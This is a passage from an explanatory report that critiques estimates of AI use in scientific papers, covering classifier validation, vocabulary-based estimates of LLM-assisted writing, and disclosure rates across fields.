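Five people checked the model's work on 911 abstracts published since 2012, with three reading each abstract. Compared with the labels they agreed on, the model's AI labels had 83% precision and 96.2% recall. Both scores were slightly higher against a second set of labels, but the researchers settled those in a further round that included the model's own answers.

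Taken at face value, these scores mean that the measured AI share is about 16% too high. Castro-Torres and colleagues argue that overestimation is unlikely, because they put false negatives at 6.7% and false positives at 0.88%. Those percentages appear to be swapped, because when precision is lower than recall, false positives must outnumber false negatives.

The way the researchers chose the 911 abstracts causes a bigger problem. They drew roughly equal numbers that the model had labelled "AI methods", "non-AI methods" and "no methods", so about a third of the sample had an AI label, compared with between 1% and 5% of all works in 2024. This does not affect precision, which concerns only the abstracts with an AI label. But recall also depends on how many AI papers the model missed, and the sample heavily under-represents abstracts without an AI label. Weighting each group by its true share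 would correct for this, but Castro-Torres and colleagues do not describe doing so.

The next table shows the correction's estimated effect, calculated for this report from the published scores. The calculation assumes exactly equal groups and applies the sample's error rates to 100,000 life science works from 2024. The model would label about 2,200 of these works as AI.

| | Sample of 911 | 100,000 life science works |
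|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI | 304 | 2,200 |
| Labelled AI correctly | 252 | 1,830 |
| Not labelled AI | 607 | 97,800 |
| AI works missed | 10 | 1,610 |
| Recall | 96% | 53% |

In the sample, the model missed about 10 AI works among 607, or 1.6%. At that rate, it would have missed about 1,610 among 97,800 works, nearly as many as it found. The life sciences would then have about 3,440 works that used AI, or 3.4%, and the measured share of 2.2% would be about a third too low rather than 16% too high.

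Ten missed works are too few for a firm estimate of recall. If the sample had by chance contained 5, recall would be about 70%, and if it had contained 18, about 40%. Some of the ten may not be real misses, since the people who read the abstracts agreed on whether a method was AI only about 75% of the time. If the researchers did weight the groups, the original recall of 96.2% stands.

Hao and colleagues' F1 score probably has the same weakness. The model's F1 score was 0.941 on one group of 16 materials science papers from 2023 or later, which is possible only if it correctly flagged eight AI papers and made one mistake. At least half of that group therefore used AI, although the model flags only about 2% of recent papers. If 1% of the unflagged papers in the full set of 41.3 million used AI, the model missed more AI papers than it found.

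## Estimates of papers written with AI help

The highest percentages in the news come from counts of AI-assisted writing. Nature's *Staggering 90% of biomedical papers now show signs of AI help* (2026) reported one such count on 20 August. The next day, Monnerat's *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (2026) covered the same result, but its title does not mention writing. The count includes papers like the invented bird study, in which a chatbot was used only to edit the English.

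### From word frequencies to a share of papers

Language models favour certain words, such as "delve" and "underscore", and these words have become much more common in papers since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) identified 379 words with a marked rise in biomedical abstracts from 2024, including ordinary ones such as "these" and "potential". To estimate the share of papers written with AI help, researchers first extend a word's earlier trend to predict how often it would appear today if nobody used a language model.

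Suppose the old trend predicts the word "crucial" in 10% of this year's abstracts, but 19% contain it. Suppose also that 40% of AI-assisted abstracts contain it. The share of abstracts with AI assistance is then:

AI-assisted share = (observed − expected) / (frequency in AI-assisted text − expected)

In this invented case it is (19 − 10) / (40 − 10), or 30%.

Researchers cannot observe the 40% directly because most authors who use a language model do not disclose it. The most cautious assumption is that every AI-assisted abstract contains the word. The divisor is then 100 − 10, and the formula gives a minimum of 10%. Several early studies reported only the gap, an even lower figure, which is 9 percentage points here.

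Word frequencies cannot reliably show whether a particular paper was written with AI help. In the example of 1,000 abstracts, "crucial" appears in 120 of the 300 AI-assisted ones and in 70 of the other 700. An editor who flagged all 190 as AI-assisted would be wrong about 70 and would miss 180 that were. Checking for many words at once reduces these errors, but some people wrote in this style long before 2022.

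### Estimates from abstracts

In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how often words appear in AI-written text by having a language model generate scientific text and counting its words. They collected 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024, from the preprint servers arXiv and bioRxiv and 15 Nature journals. They sampled up to 2,000 papers a month from each field or source.

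By September 2024, language models had substantially modified an estimated 22.5% of the sentences in computer science abstracts, 8.9% in the Nature journals and 7.7% in mathematics. These estimates are meant to exclude basic corrections of spelling and grammar. The same method gave 2.4% to 3.4% for these three groups in November 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, so a few percentage points of each estimate may be error.

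These estimates are shares of sentences, so the share of papers could be much higher. If AI modified half the sentences in each AI-assisted abstract, 22.5% of sentences would correspond to 45% of abstracts.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, applied the same approach to the adjectives in abstracts. They studied 5,235,012 papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 in 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their subject in a standard ranking. Their figures imply that the AI share of text was about 17% in the first quarter of 2025. The share grew fastest in the physical sciences, in non-English-speaking countries and in journals with mostly open-access articles.

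He and Bu caution that their method works only for groups of papers. It may also mistake formulaic technical prose, or the habits of non-native English speakers, for AI text. These ways of writing are older than ChatGPT, so they are more likely to inflate the estimated level of AI use than its growth.

### Estimates from full texts

In *The diffusion of large language models in published academic articles* (2026), Siler analysed the full texts of 7.3 million articles that Elsevier, Frontiers, MDPI and PLoS published from 2020 to 2025. Siler scored each article by how often it used 228 words that had become sharply more common after 2022. An estimated 12% of articles showed signs of a language model in 2023, and 57% in 2025. The sample covers many disciplines, but the choice of publishers may raise these estimates, since He and Bu found more AI text at Frontiers and MDPI than at Elsevier,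 Springer Nature or Wiley.

The figure in the Nature story comes from Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak's *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026). They examined 1,194,287 English-language papers from 2017 to 2025 in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They included only papers with introduction, methods, results and discussion sections.

Holzwarth and colleagues fitted a straight line to word frequencies from 2018 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. They counted papers that contained any word from a set large enough that nearly every AI-assisted paper should contain at least one. The minimum from the formula is then close to the true share. Their result for 2024 abstracts was 31%, while earlier studies based on the plain gap had estimated that 12% to 16% of that year's papers were written with AI help.

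| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| 255-word passage from the discussion | 10% | 35% | 57% | 68% |
| 255-word passage from the methods | 3% | 14% | 28% | 32% |
| 255-word passage from anywhere in the paper | 7% | 21% | 36% | 40% |

The 89% figure is for December alone, and the figure for all of 2025 is 77%. A paper counts if any part of it shows signs of AI assistance. Among random 255-word passages, about the length of an abstract, 40% showed such signs in December.

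In 2025, an estimated 37% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries were written with AI help, compared with 72% of those from the rest of the world. This gap is consistent with many authors using language models to translate or polish their English.

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) counted how often 38 marker words appeared in 207,111 astronomy preprints from 2015 to mid-2026. To learn how often these words appear in AI-assisted text, they examined 392 papers whose authors said they had used a language model. They estimated that 20% of papers had AI-assisted text in 2024, 54% in 2025 and 87% in the first half of 2026.

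### How much depends on the expected frequency

Nobody can observe how scientists would have written without language models, so Saad and Ting had to make an assumption about it. They got 54% for 2025 by assuming that the use of marker words would have kept rising at its pre-2020 rate, and about 80% by assuming that the rise had stopped in 2020. They consider the lower figure more realistic, and none of their other variations gave an estimate below 36%.

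telescoper (2026), in *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?*, a blog post by an editor at the *Open Journal of Astrophysics*, objects that the analysis seems to attribute every change since 2022 to language models. That is not quite right, because the main estimate allows for the earlier drift. But the post also proposes a useful test: compare 2006–2010 with 2011–2015, when there were no chatbots, and see whether similar changes appear. If they do, a straight line is a poor guide to how vocabulary changes.

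The biomedical estimate is especially sensitive to the assumption of a straight-line trend. For their comparison of countries, Holzwarth and colleagues used a fixed set of 251 words. At least one of these words appeared in 83% of papers in 2022 and 95% in 2025, and they estimated that 68% of the 2025 papers were AI-assisted. That implies that about 84% would have contained at least one of the words without AI help. If the true expected frequency were 90%, the AI-assisted share would be (95 − 90) / (100 − 90), or 50%. They tested their procedure on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation supplied the expected frequencies, so it did not test the straight-line assumption.

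Longer papers create another problem, because a long text is more likely to contain any given word. Saad and Ting applied the same kind of calculation to their astronomy papers and got 47% for the marker words. Neutral words such as "galaxy" and "temperature" should have given zero but gave 51%. The median astronomy paper had grown from about 4,500 to 6,400 words in a decade. Saad and Ting avoided the problem in their own estimate by counting marker words relative to each paper's length.

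Saad and Ting tested only astronomy papers, so their result does not show that the biomedical figure is wrong by the same amount. The 255-word passages offer a partial check because their length is fixed. On that measure, about two-thirds of discussion sections still showed signs of AI assistance in December 2025, so "most papers" is a safer conclusion than "nearly all papers".

### Changing vocabulary

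People who read a lot of AI text may start using words that are common in it, which would make the estimates too high. Holzwarth and colleagues cite evidence that this has happened in speech. They expect the effect to be smaller and slower than direct AI editing, but acknowledge that their straight-line projection becomes less reliable each year.

Estimates can also be too low, because models change and authors learn which words look suspicious. In astronomy, "delve" has become less common since mid-2024, while "underscore" and "notably" were still rising in 2026. Saad and Ting estimate that AI-assisted papers used the marker words 3.5 times as often as other papers in 2023, but only 1.5 times as often by 2026.

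In the invented example, suppose the true share stays at 30%. If the frequency of "crucial" in abstracts written without AI rises from 10% to 13%, a researcher who still assumes 10% will report 37%. If instead the word's frequency in AI-assisted abstracts falls from 40% to 25%, a researcher who still assumes 40% will report 15%.

Saad and Ting allow for fading words by measuring their frequency again in papers that disclose AI use. This works only if authors who disclose AI use choose these words about as often as AI-assisted authors who don't disclose it. If the disclosing authors used them twice as often, the 2025 estimate would rise by 22 percentage points.

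### Light editing and full drafting

Saad and Ting count a paper even if its author used a language model only to correct the grammar in one section. Almost all the disclosures they read mention grammar, clarity or language editing. Siler's 57% also includes articles with only subtle traces of AI use, along with those that a model mostly or entirely wrote. In a survey of 5,229 researchers that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, 28% had used a language model to edit a paper, and 8% had used one to write a first draft.

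In Nanyang Technological University's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026), Richard She ran thousands of biomedical articles through Pangram, a program that classifies passages as human- or AI-written. Pangram flagged at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the 2025 papers, much lower than the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimate from vocabulary. The samples differ and Pangram may miss some AI text, but much of the gap could come from light AI editing, which changes words without replacing whole passages.

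### How many authors disclose it

He and Bu also searched full texts for statements about AI use. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, 76 (about 0.1%) disclosed in their methods or acknowledgements that AI had helped with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later. For the first quarter of 2025, they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for every one that disclosed it. This may understate the gap, because it compares the share of papers that disclosed AI use with what is probably the share of text that showed signs of it.

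About 70% of the journals required authors to disclose AI use, but AI text grew just as fast in those journals as in the others. Some authors whose papers contain no disclosure may still have followed the rules. A few journals collect disclosures through a submission system or cover letter, so they would not appear in a search of the published paper. Some publishers also exempt "light editing", which has no clear boundary, according to Bradford in the magazine *The Scientist*. He and Bu suggest that other authors may not disclose AI use because they fear harsher reviews or damage to their reputation.

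In astronomy, 0.81% of papers in 2025 disclosed AI use, or about one paper for every 66 that showed signs of it. Saad and Ting checked 150 papers in which their search had detected no disclosure, and found no disclosures that it had missed.

Some newer rates are far higher. *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools*, Abrishami's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a language model. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* found that the rate for mathematics preprints on arXiv rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. These figures can include uses other than writing, so they do not show that disclosure of writing help has risen as much.

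### Why the shares cannot be added

The two counts can't simply be added, because one paper can belong to both. If 77 of 100 papers had AI-assisted writing and 5 used AI as a method, the sum is 82, but only 77 papers used AI in either way if all 5 also had help with their writing. Saad and Ting's own paper is arguably an example, since telescoper notes that Claude, a language model, assisted with both the analysis and the writing.

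To find the true total, researchers would have to check the same papers for both AI help with writing and AI use in the research. They could not simply combine existing results, because the writing estimates apply to groups of papers and do not identify which papers had help. The published shares also cover different fields and years. Even a correct total would count a paper whose grammar was corrected by a chatbot the same as one that used a neural network to find tumours.

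Papers that disclose AI writing help can be miscounted as papers that study AI or use it in research. Many journals ask authors to report this help in the methods section, where software that searches full texts for AI methods could count "we used ChatGPT to edit the manuscript" as part of the research. At a disclosure rate of 0.43%, this could add less than half a percentage point to the AI share, but the possible error grows as more authors disclose. Some uses of AI in mathematics fit neither category well. In August 2026, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research in 6% of the mathematics preprints. This may mean help with a proof, since the field has little data to analyse.
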